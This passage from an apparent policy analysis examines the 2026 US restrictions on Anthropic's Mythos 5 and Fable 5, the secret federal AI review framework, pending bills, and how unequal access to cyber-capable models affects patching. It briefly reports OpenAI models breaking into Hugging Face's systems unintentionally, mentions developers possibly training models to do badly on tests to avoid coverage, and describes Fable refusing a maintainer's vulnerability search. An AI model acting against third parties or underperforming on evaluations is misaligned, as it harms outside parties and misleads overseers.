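The law scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a more promising argument, that some of a model's outputs may be controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to develop an item already under export control. This might apply to a working exploit, so the argument would fit Mythos 5, which writes exploits for approved users, better than Fable 5, which blocks most such requests. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help to develop.

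Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and put them into a temporary category on its published control list, so that every developer would know what triggers a licence requirement. But the category would have to define dangerous cyber capabilities without covering ordinary security work, which negotiators found hard when they wrote the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

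### What defenders lost

The shutdown hurt defenders less than it might have, because it did not affect Anthropic's older models. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could keep using it, and anyone could still buy GPT-5.5. Fable 5 customers lost a strong general model but little help with security, since its safeguards blocked most cyber work. Defenders who had just received Mythos 5 lost the most. The approved American organisations went without it for two weeks, and everyone else for nearly three.

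DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. This fits badly with the official's stated reason for the lockdown. If the aim was to harden national security systems before anyone could attack them with such a model, the NSA was among the agencies that most needed access. The NSA's director had reportedly described how easily Mythos broke into classified systems in a test.

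CISA, which protects civilian federal networks and helps infrastructure operators such as banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos Preview in April, when some other agencies were already using the model (Axios, *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials discussed in June having CISA coordinate Mythos scans of federal networks. The agency received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model. A week later, it still had no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

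When Trump told CISA on 2 June to help rural hospitals and local utilities get advanced tools, including covered models, within 30 days, the agency still did not have full access to the best-known model of this kind. The April delay was unrelated to export law. It shows that access can be uneven even within one government, since the agency with the broadest duty to protect civilians was not the first to get it.

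A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government urging it to lift the controls. As Hoefer (2026) understands it in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, they argued that comparable models could already do what Fable and Mythos did, so controlling these two would deny an adversary very little.

The lasting harm to defenders may be uncertainty about access. A security team that builds its work around one hosted model now has to plan for losing access to it in an evening. It can keep a second supplier ready, but this takes money and staff, so a large bank will find it easier than a small utility.

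### The security case and the cost to allies' trust

Hoefer distinguishes two theories of when a government should control a model. Under the incremental-risk theory, officials ask whether the model lets adversaries do something they could not do with other tools. Under the capability-based theory, a dangerous capability is reason enough for controls, even if other models have it too.

Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk theory when it pointed to GPT-5.5. The argument is persuasive about the finding that Anthropic reviewed, if the company described it correctly. It is less persuasive about Mythos 5 as a whole, because Anthropic had itself restricted that model over its cyber capabilities and could hardly claim that everyone already had access to an equally capable model.

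The best defence of the order, in Hoefer's account, is that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. On 12 June, officials had a worrying report but were not certain how far the weakness extended. A mistaken pause would deprive customers of the models for a few weeks, while mistakenly letting the release continue might allow a foreign intelligence service to collect exploits or training data that nobody could take back. There was also a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the government had never raised the matter, but if the report was true, the case for haste was much stronger.

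This justifies a short pause better than it justifies the pause the government chose. The directive did not cover GPT-5.5, nor did it cover Mythos Preview, which organisations in more than 15 countries had recently been invited to use. It gained at most 19 days, about a tenth of the time open-weight models have recently needed to catch up. Nobody has published evidence that the government hardened its systems enough in those days to make the release safer. The department's 30 June evaluation may contain such evidence, or it may have relied mainly on Anthropic's promises.

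The nationality rule is the hardest part to defend. Since Anthropic had to shut out everyone, the rule protected the country no better than a general suspension would have, and it put Britain and Japan in the same category as Russia. The directive made no exception for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. After 26 June, a foreign engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a power company in an allied country needed a licence from the Commerce Department.

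Allies have more reason to worry about a repeat than about the original two-week interruption, which they might forgive in an emergency. The US government could cut off access again by private letter, while a hospital in an allied country is using an American model to repair its systems. Allied governments therefore have a stronger motive to pay for alternatives, even inferior ones, which would leave the United States with less influence over who gets cyber-capable AI. On the public evidence, this drawback probably outweighed the security gained. That judgement would change if the report about the China-linked group proved correct, or if the safeguards had failed more widely than Anthropic believed.

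Much of the harm came from the way the government intervened. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Hoefer points out that the government already had a body able to test models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but no published standard linking test results to restrictions. He also warns that agencies may drift towards the capability-based theory because it is easier to administer. To judge incremental risk, officials need to know what every other important model can do, which changes each month.

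### The unpublished framework

The framework due on 1 August could have supplied such a standard. A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished it on time. But the official would not describe its contents, and told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft.

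The next day at the White House, officials presented the framework to a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies that attended agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks for information about it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

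*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites people briefed at the meetings as saying that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, they must keep the model in a highly secure environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Nolan notes that limiting employees' access would fill a common gap in earlier proposals, since companies often use powerful models internally long before outsiders see them.

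The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exemption spares their developers some work, but it means the review does not apply to the models criminals can obtain most easily. The exemption may also hurt the developers. Some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, and companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

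The public knows very little about how trusted partners are selected. The order requires the developer and the government to select them jointly. Axios had expected the framework to identify who would get early access, but after the August meetings it was still unclear who the partners would be, or whether a foreign government could be one. Officials in Brussels declined to comment and those in London did not reply, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The clearest evidence of the government's role is in Anthropic's published terms, under which the government takes part in reviewing each new applicant for Specialized Access.

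Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if they wanted to avoid being covered. There is less reason to keep the criteria for choosing partners secret, since publishing them would help defenders qualify and would not help an attacker much. A water company that knew it needed two security engineers and a tested recovery plan, for example, could get them. Currently, a defender can learn more about how Anthropic or OpenAI will judge its application than about how the US government will.

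Critics with very different politics have objected to the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private. Thierer's description goes further than the order, which does not authorise compulsory licensing. But it fits the events of June fairly well, when one company lost its models through a government letter and another limited its release at the government's request.

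### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these informal arrangements with law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. According to the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, they took it from a 269-page draft on AI policy that had appeared only seven weeks earlier. The House sent the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security apparatus.

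By early December the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stricter state laws.

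Any of these proposals would explicitly give the government a power that it exercised in June through a strained reading of export law. They would also move the main decisions away from the NSA, whose director now decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department is civilian, but it also sent Anthropic the letter. Whether a regulator there would be more open depends on what the law requires it to publish and whether companies can appeal.

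The revised FRONTIER Act would change the least for developers because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that Trump's order says it does not authorise. The effect on defenders would depend largely on how long approval took. If a regulator took six months, defenders could lose their whole head start unless the regulator let some of them use the model in the meantime. The regulator would then need criteria for choosing them, which the executive order did not provide.

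The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could learn about a dangerous capability before the developer was ready to sell it. It would also make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it would not obviously cover a customer who deliberately uses a model to attack a hospital. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, about three times as long as open-weight models have recently taken to match a restricted one.

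## How unequal access becomes unequal security

A restricted model does not improve security until people confirm, report and patch the flaws it finds, and others install the patches. Only the people looking for flaws need access to the model. A clinic that no access programme would accept can therefore become safer when a browser maker uses the model to find and fix flaws in its browser. An approved company can still be exposed if nobody there has time to deal with the findings.

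### Benefits without access

On 21 April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150, with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it had found using Mythos Preview. Anyone who installed the update got all the fixes, whether or not Anthropic would have given them access to the model. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that reaches people who took no part in producing it. Spillovers are the main reason a programme with 200 members can protect many millions of people.

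Customers benefit most easily when the software's maker also runs it. If the clinic keeps its appointments in an online service, the provider patches its own servers and the clinic has nothing to install. Just Security expects that organisations unable to afford strong defences may move to such services in large numbers, which would leave a few big companies responsible for much of the world's security. Even Chinese and Russian organisations could gain some protection by buying software from Project Glasswing's members.

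### An example with 1,000 flaws

Suppose an organisation's software contains N flaws. The makers fix a share r of them, and the organisation has installed the updates on a share a of its computers. The average computer is then left with this many flaws:

N × (1 − r × a)

The formula multiplies r by a because a flaw disappears from a computer only if the maker fixes it and somebody installs the fix. Here are the results for 1,000 flaws, with invented values for r and a:

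| Organisation | Share fixed (r) | Share updated (a) | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme member that scans its own code | 0.8 | 0.9 | 280 |
| Outsider that updates quickly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 550 |
| Outsider that updates slowly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 850 |
| Outsider with local software that nobody scans | 0 | any | 1,000 |

The fast updater gets rid of 450 flaws without using the model. It would get rid of another 270 if it were in the member's position, while the slow updater would get rid of 300 more if it updated as quickly as the fast one. In this example, prompt updates remove slightly more flaws than membership does.

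Fast updaters also benefit more than slow ones when software makers fix more flaws. If the makers fixed 80% of the flaws instead of half, the fast updater would have 280 left instead of 550, while the slow one would have 760 instead of 850. All four organisations started with 1,000 flaws and none now has more, but the gap between the best and the worst has grown from zero to 720.

A count of flaws is only a rough guide to safety. Many flaws are harmless or out of an attacker's reach, and Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. The count also excludes stolen passwords and the flaws that new code introduces.

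The chance of a break-in is also not proportional to the number of flaws, since an intruder may need only one. If each remaining flaw had an independent 0.1% chance of letting someone in during a year, the member's risk would be 24% and the unscanned organisation's 63%. If more capable attackers raised that chance to 1% per flaw, the member's risk would be 94% and the unscanned organisation's above 99%. Against such attackers, removing most of the flaws achieves little unless the organisation also has defences that limit what an intruder can do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks, recommends measures such as a second proof of identity at login and detailed activity logs, partly because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

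### Where the benefits stop

Software makers with restricted models mostly examine code that many people use. If a contractor wrote the clinic's booking program ten years ago, no member of Project Glasswing has a reason to look at it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that security spending by companies such as Apple and Google also protects their customers, but that these customers often run enough of their own software and infrastructure that they need to invest in security too. An ordinary model could probably find many of the flaws in the booking program, so the clinic may need a programmer more than access to Mythos.

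Old systems are harder to protect because some have no patches available. A hospital scanner may run an operating system whose maker stopped supporting it years ago. If the current version still shares code with the old one, attackers can study a patch for the current version to learn where to look for flaws in the old one.

An administrator who promptly installs every release can also miss fixes. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces research on what Nisimi calls "backport gaps". These occur when a project's developers fix a flaw in the main copy of the code, where everyone can see the change, but do not add the fix to the version people use. Bressers says these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

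Much software also reaches users through a chain of other people's projects. The maintainer of a small library fixes a flaw, a larger program has to adopt the new library, and a distributor has to package the program. If each of the three passes on 80% of fixes, only 51% reach users. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, describes the strain from the point of view of a packager for the Linux distribution Gentoo. When one project in the chain becomes unreliable, the people who depend on it have to take on its work, and there is a limit to how much one person can do.

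Installing patches, the last step, was already getting slower before the new models arrived. CyberScoop reported that, in Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. AI discoveries probably don't explain the decline, because the data predate the surge in them, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). But the surge has since given the same organisations more patches to install. Microsoft's monthly update for August 2026 alone fixed 418 vulnerabilities, according to Marinho's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (2026).

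### When a patch helps attackers

Attackers can learn from a patch what flaw it fixes, so releasing a patch can make people who don't install it less safe than they were. In the example, the makers fix 500 of the 1,000 flaws. The slow updater's computers still have an average of 350 of those 500 flaws each, and the flaws are now public.

Suppose attackers are k times as likely to use a flaw with a public patch as one without, so each flaw with a public patch counts as k ordinary ones. The slow updater started with 1,000 flaws and now has 500 without a patch and 350 with patches it hasn't installed. This is equivalent to 500 + 350k ordinary flaws, which is worse than before if k is more than about 1.4. The fast updater now has the equivalent of 500 + 50k, which is worse only if k is more than 10. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of available patches the organisation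 has installed. It doesn't depend on how many flaws the makers fix.

The value of k was once high. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions, and 7% without them. That ratio, about 12, is high enough to leave even the fast updater worse off until it has updated more of its computers. But GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws unaided. As attackers' models get better at this, a patch adds less to what attackers can discover without it. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that attackers can already ask their own model instead of waiting for a disclosure. If so, k is now closer to 1, and publishing a patch harms slow updaters less than it used to.

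Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in OCaml. In August 2026 a user privately reported a flaw that let visitors request files outside the folder a website was meant to share. About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy posted a fix for public review, the maintainer's own website began receiving requests that tried this kind of attack. Such requests are common, so the timing could be a coincidence, though Madhavapeddy says these requests matched the pattern of the bug.

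Before posting the fix, Madhavapeddy, the maintainer, asked Claude Fable to look for related problems in the code. Fable refused because he had no access to Project Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several such problems, and Madhavapeddy's agent produced a working exploit in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy also notes that Google can send small Chrome updates straight to users, while the maintainers of a library do not control the computers it runs on. Users of a large company's browser may therefore have a fix before most attackers have studied it, but a library's users have to wait for other developers to adopt the new version.

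### What the repair figures count

The best-known figures from 2026 cover different sets of flaws. Anthropic's total of more than 10,000 serious flaws covers those the first Glasswing partners found, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, for instance, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, so the total measures only how many were found.

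Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as security bugs and fixed them in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* reports that only three warranted CVE numbers, so the 271 were probably less alarming than some headlines suggested. But CVE numbers are a poor measure of how many flaws a software maker has fixed, because makers can fix bugs without publishing a separate notice for each. One outside developer estimated that the fixes took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

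The worst figures are for a third collection, the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source projects. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with its public ledger of disclosures. By September, 10.5% of the findings were in the ledger and 0.8% were marked as fixed.

Both percentages use a very broad denominator. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these findings, or "candidates", as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Some will turn out to be wrong, trivial or less severe than Claude estimated. By Garrity's count, maintainers gave a high or critical rating to 51.3% of the findings they assessed, not the roughly 60% reported in some accounts. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, compared with 202 in the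 ledger. The higher figure would make the share fixed 1.6%.

The table shows how the open-source work has developed. The figures for May and November come from Anthropic, and those for late August come from Garrity's count of the ledger entries, excluding withdrawn and duplicate ones.

| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
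| Patched | 97 | 202 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers are coping, since they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The patch rate there, 12% of reported flaws, is still low but gives a rather different impression from "under 1%". It also doesn't measure how many users are protected, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

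### Whether the bottleneck has eased

The share of reported flaws with a patch roughly doubled between May and November, but the number of reported flaws without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Projects patched flaws at nearly the same pace throughout, about 3.4 a day from May to late August and 3.1 a day from then until November, according to the dashboard's figures. These figures may be too pessimistic, since maintainers received many of the reports only recently and Anthropic misses some fixes that projects make without an announcement. Anthropic also removed duplicate reports from the November totals.

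Findings also wait before they reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would decline to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Its list of these flaws would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

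In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its candidate vulnerabilities to maintainers. At the average pace since May, sending the rest would take about four years, although many will not deserve a report.

Sending reports faster would not solve the problem. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers wanted them that way, so maintainers have to check those themselves. Mistaken reports take up a lot of their time, because anyone can easily produce a plausible report with a model. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames backlogs for the closure of some bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws.

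Companies repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Anthropic says these companies were faster largely because they own the code. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the flaws may not have been equally serious, but a thirtyfold difference is hard to explain by severity alone.

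In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans through its OSS Scanner, which uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). The scans are another form of outputs-only access.

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes one early user's encouraging experience with the scanner. The developer pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, largely alone and as a hobby. The scanner sent 372 reports. The developer tested them, found no false alarms, and fixed about 200 in four days with help from Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model. That is nearly a third as many patches as Anthropic had counted across all the projects it had reported flaws to.

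The reports came with patches, but these often needed more work because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left similar bugs nearby. The developer's employer also had to set aside two weeks of paid time. Madhavapeddy says maintainers' capacity has stayed flat partly because they lack access to models like Mythos and partly because it is hard to write a patch that breaks nothing else. In pancake's case, ordinary models were good enough for the repairs, and the restricted model was needed only for the search. If other projects are similar, paying maintainers for their time would do more to clear the backlog than giving them Mythos.

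### When wider access helps defenders more than attackers

If everyone gets a better tool for finding flaws, either side could come out ahead. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with a simple model. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. The expected number of usable zero-days is

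A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side finds more than N. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and both sides always find equally many. If each finds 100, they will mostly be different ones, and the attacker ends up with 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250. But if each finds 900, the attacker is back to 90, because the defender has missed so few. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. The turning point comes when the defender has found half of the flaws.

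The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. Anthropic's ledger shows some sign of this overlap. Garrity found 18 flaws in it that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

How close defenders are to the turning point seems to vary by program. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw in the heavily audited curl, which suggests that curl's maintainers had already found most of what such a model can find. But after pancake used OpenAI's Daybreak early in the year and fixed everything it found, Mythos still produced 372 reports. Following them up led to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates. Similarly, one model found 22 confirmed flaws in Firefox and the next found 271. A stronger model can find flaws that earlier models could not, which moves the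 turning point further away.

Murphy and Stone object mainly that the argument assumes defenders will invest, while many organisations don't. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to write and install a fix. Replacing the defender's share of discoveries, D/N, with r × a from the earlier example makes both problems easier to see. The attacker can then use A × (1 − r × a) flaws.

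Suppose that wider access doubles the number of flaws attackers find, from 100 to 200, and lets software makers fix 80% of flaws instead of 50%. In the last row, the owner of some local software also gets access, fixes 80% of the software's flaws and updates 90% of its computers.

| Organisation | Usable flaws before | Usable flaws after |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider that updates quickly | 55 | 56 |
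| Outsider that updates slowly | 85 | 152 |
| Local software that nobody scans | 100 | 200 |
| Local software that its owner begins to scan | 100 | 56 |

The same release barely changes the fast updater's exposure, nearly doubles the slow updater's, and helps the owner who starts scanning its own code. When attackers find twice as many flaws, an organisation's exposure stays the same only if the release also removes half of its remaining flaws. The case for wider access is therefore strongest for defenders who have their own code and the staff to repair it, because others with access will not find and fix the flaws in that code for them.

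*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence is not very useful, and that the aim should be to shift the balance towards defence either way. The table supports the first point, since the answer differs between organisations facing the same attackers. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) does conclude that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

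The slow updater would gain more from updating more of its computers than from a better model. If it still updated only 30% of them, attackers could use 140 of the 200 flaws they find, even if software makers fixed every flaw. If it updated 90%, attackers could use 110, even if the makers still fixed only half.

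## Who is left out within a country

Organisations often install updates slowly because they are short of money and staff. A large bank can pay a team to work almost entirely on updates. A school, a small hospital, a town council or a water utility may have a single technician to look after all its computers, and a small business may have none. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may work on it only at weekends. Better AI models widen the gap in security between the bank and the others if only the bank can act on what the models find.

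### The security poverty line

The security specialist Wendy Nather named this problem in 2013, according to Aspen Digital. In Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty*, Nather defines the "security poverty line" as "the line below which an organization cannot be effectively protected", and says that organisations below it lack money, expertise, capability and influence.

The obvious shortages are money and expertise, but organisations can also lack capability and influence. Capability is the practical power to act on what they know. A clinic may employ a good technician who still can't switch off the booking system during opening hours. Influence matters because other companies design much of the clinic's equipment. If a bank threatens to leave a supplier over an unfixed flaw, the supplier will probably listen, but a clinic that buys one scanner every ten years has no such leverage.

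The line rises as attacks become cheaper, so an organisation that was adequately protected last year can fall below it without cutting its budget.

Jisc, the body that runs British universities' networks, summarised one of Nather's talks in *Security Poverty* (2022). The summary adds that most security guidance and tools suit organisations above the line. It also argues that being better protected than others is not enough, because a breach at a weak organisation can harm a strong one that shares data or suppliers with it. Large companies therefore have a selfish reason to help small ones.

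### What the latest survey found

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that small organisations (by revenue) were twice as likely as large ones to say that their resilience, meaning their ability to withstand and recover from attacks, was insufficient. Among non-governmental organisations, 37% said the same, compared with 23% of public bodies and 11% of private companies. Small organisations were also more likely to say they lacked security skills (46%, against 29% of large ones).

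The World Economic Forum collected 873 responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804, from 92 countries, after checking respondents' qualifications. The remaining respondents included 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives.

The respondents were judging their own organisations, and a school with no head of security was unlikely to take part, so the survey may understate the gap. But it combines many countries, so part of the difference between small and large organisations may be a difference between poor and rich countries. The survey closed six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it does not measure how restricted models affected the gap.

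It reports that 85% of organisations with insufficient resilience said they were missing critical people and skills, compared with 22% of highly resilient ones. These figures don't prove that hiring would close the gap, because an executive who knows the security team is understaffed will probably give a low answer to both questions. A more useful finding is that the main obstacles to using AI for security were insufficient knowledge or skills (54%), the need for human oversight (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%), rather than the price of the tools.

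### Four barriers to using a restricted model

People who complain about unequal "access" may mean any of four problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Permission is the barrier that developers and governments control directly. In May, suppliers of the technology that runs industrial plants were annoyed that Anthropic had left them out of the Mythos rollout, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Such suppliers generally have engineers who can read a flaw report and change the code, so permission may have been the only thing they lacked.

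Price matters most to people who earn nothing from their software, such as volunteer maintainers, and to public bodies that have to set their budgets a year ahead.

Free access to a model does not give an organization the skill to use its findings. Suppose a developer gives a hospital free use of Mythos and the model reports that a program mishandles long names. Somebody still has to judge whether the report is correct and whether an outsider can reach that program. At a water utility, staff may also need to know what happens to the pumps if the program stops. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators need more workers who understand the physical systems they defend.

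Finally, an organisation may understand a flaw but lack the capacity to repair it. The product's maker may have gone out of business, or a water utility may have no spare machine on which to test a patch before installing it on the one that treats the town's water. A better model helps in these cases only if it can also do some of the repair work, and even then staff need time to install the fix.

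### The price of one scan

Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The price of a scan depends on how many input and output tokens it uses, which varies widely, so the token counts here are invented.

Suppose the clinic's booking program has 250 files, and a separate copy of the model examines each one. Each copy processes 400,000 input tokens as it reads the file and related code, runs tests and rechecks its results, and it writes 20,000 output tokens. The scan reports 40 flaws, of which 30 need a fix. A programmer who costs $75 an hour takes two hours to check each report and eight hours to write and test each fix.

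| Task | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | 100 million tokens | $800 |
| Model output | 5 million tokens | $200 |
| Checking the reports | 80 hours | $6,000 |
| Writing and testing fixes | 240 hours | $18,000 |
| Total | | $25,000 |

The scan accounts for 4% of the total. If Anthropic provided the scan for free, the clinic would still need $24,000 and eight weeks of a programmer's time.

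Both parts of the estimate could be much too high. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests used about the same number of tokens and cost only about $85 with older Claude models. The maintainer of radare2 fixed about 200 flaws in four days, and at that pace the clinic's 30 fixes would take less than a day and cost less than the scan. But that maintainer knew the program intimately, whereas the contractor who wrote the clinic's program left years ago. The largest expense in the example comes from having nobody who knows the code, and cheaper tokens would do little to reduce it.

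### Subsidies and free scans

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several schemes for defenders with little money.

| Scheme | Announced | Size | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | 21 August | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source projects |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | 3 September | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers |
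| OpenAI's government discount | 10 September | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 | US federal, state, local and tribal bodies |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 8 October | Free periodic scans | Established, important open-source projects |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 8 October | 11 founding partners | Firms that protect infrastructure, and their customers |

The Defender Advantage Fund will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants, so a small project is more likely to benefit from a grantee's work than to receive a grant. The grants consist of credits for using Claude, which can help a maintainer draft patches but don't pay the maintainer. TNW (2026) was therefore only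 partly right that the money "points at the real bottleneck", which is patching. For paying maintainers, the $4 million in cash that Anthropic gave to open-source security organisations under Project Glasswing may be worth more per dollar.

OSS Scanner deals with a different delay, the backlog of findings waiting for human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this backlog to a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic also times its ordinary reports partly by how many the maintainers already have, so an overloaded project may wait longer to hear about a flaw. Projects that join the scanner get the model's reports immediately, without human review, and have to check them themselves.

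The early results are good. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings in 48 projects from an early version. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". The test covered only findings rated high or critical, and Anthropic warns that reports can overstate a flaw's severity or misunderstand what a project is supposed to protect against. But with one false report in 97, maintainers have a much smaller checking burden than when most of the AI reports they received were worthless.

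The scanner's rules exclude many of the projects that struggle most. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that brand-new projects and copies of existing ones do not usually qualify, and that the service suits projects "already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since more reports would not help a volunteer who already has a backlog of unread ones, but it means the free scans go mainly to projects above the security poverty line. Projects can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted and what sort of patches they want, and they can pause the reports. Unreviewed findings also have no 90-day publication deadline, which takes some pressure off small teams.

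OpenAI's $1 billion is by far the largest sum, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that it is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility cannot use it to hire a technician or replace an old controller. If OpenAI's prices were similar to those in the clinic example, $1 billion would buy a million scans, and fixing the problems they found would cost $24 billion.

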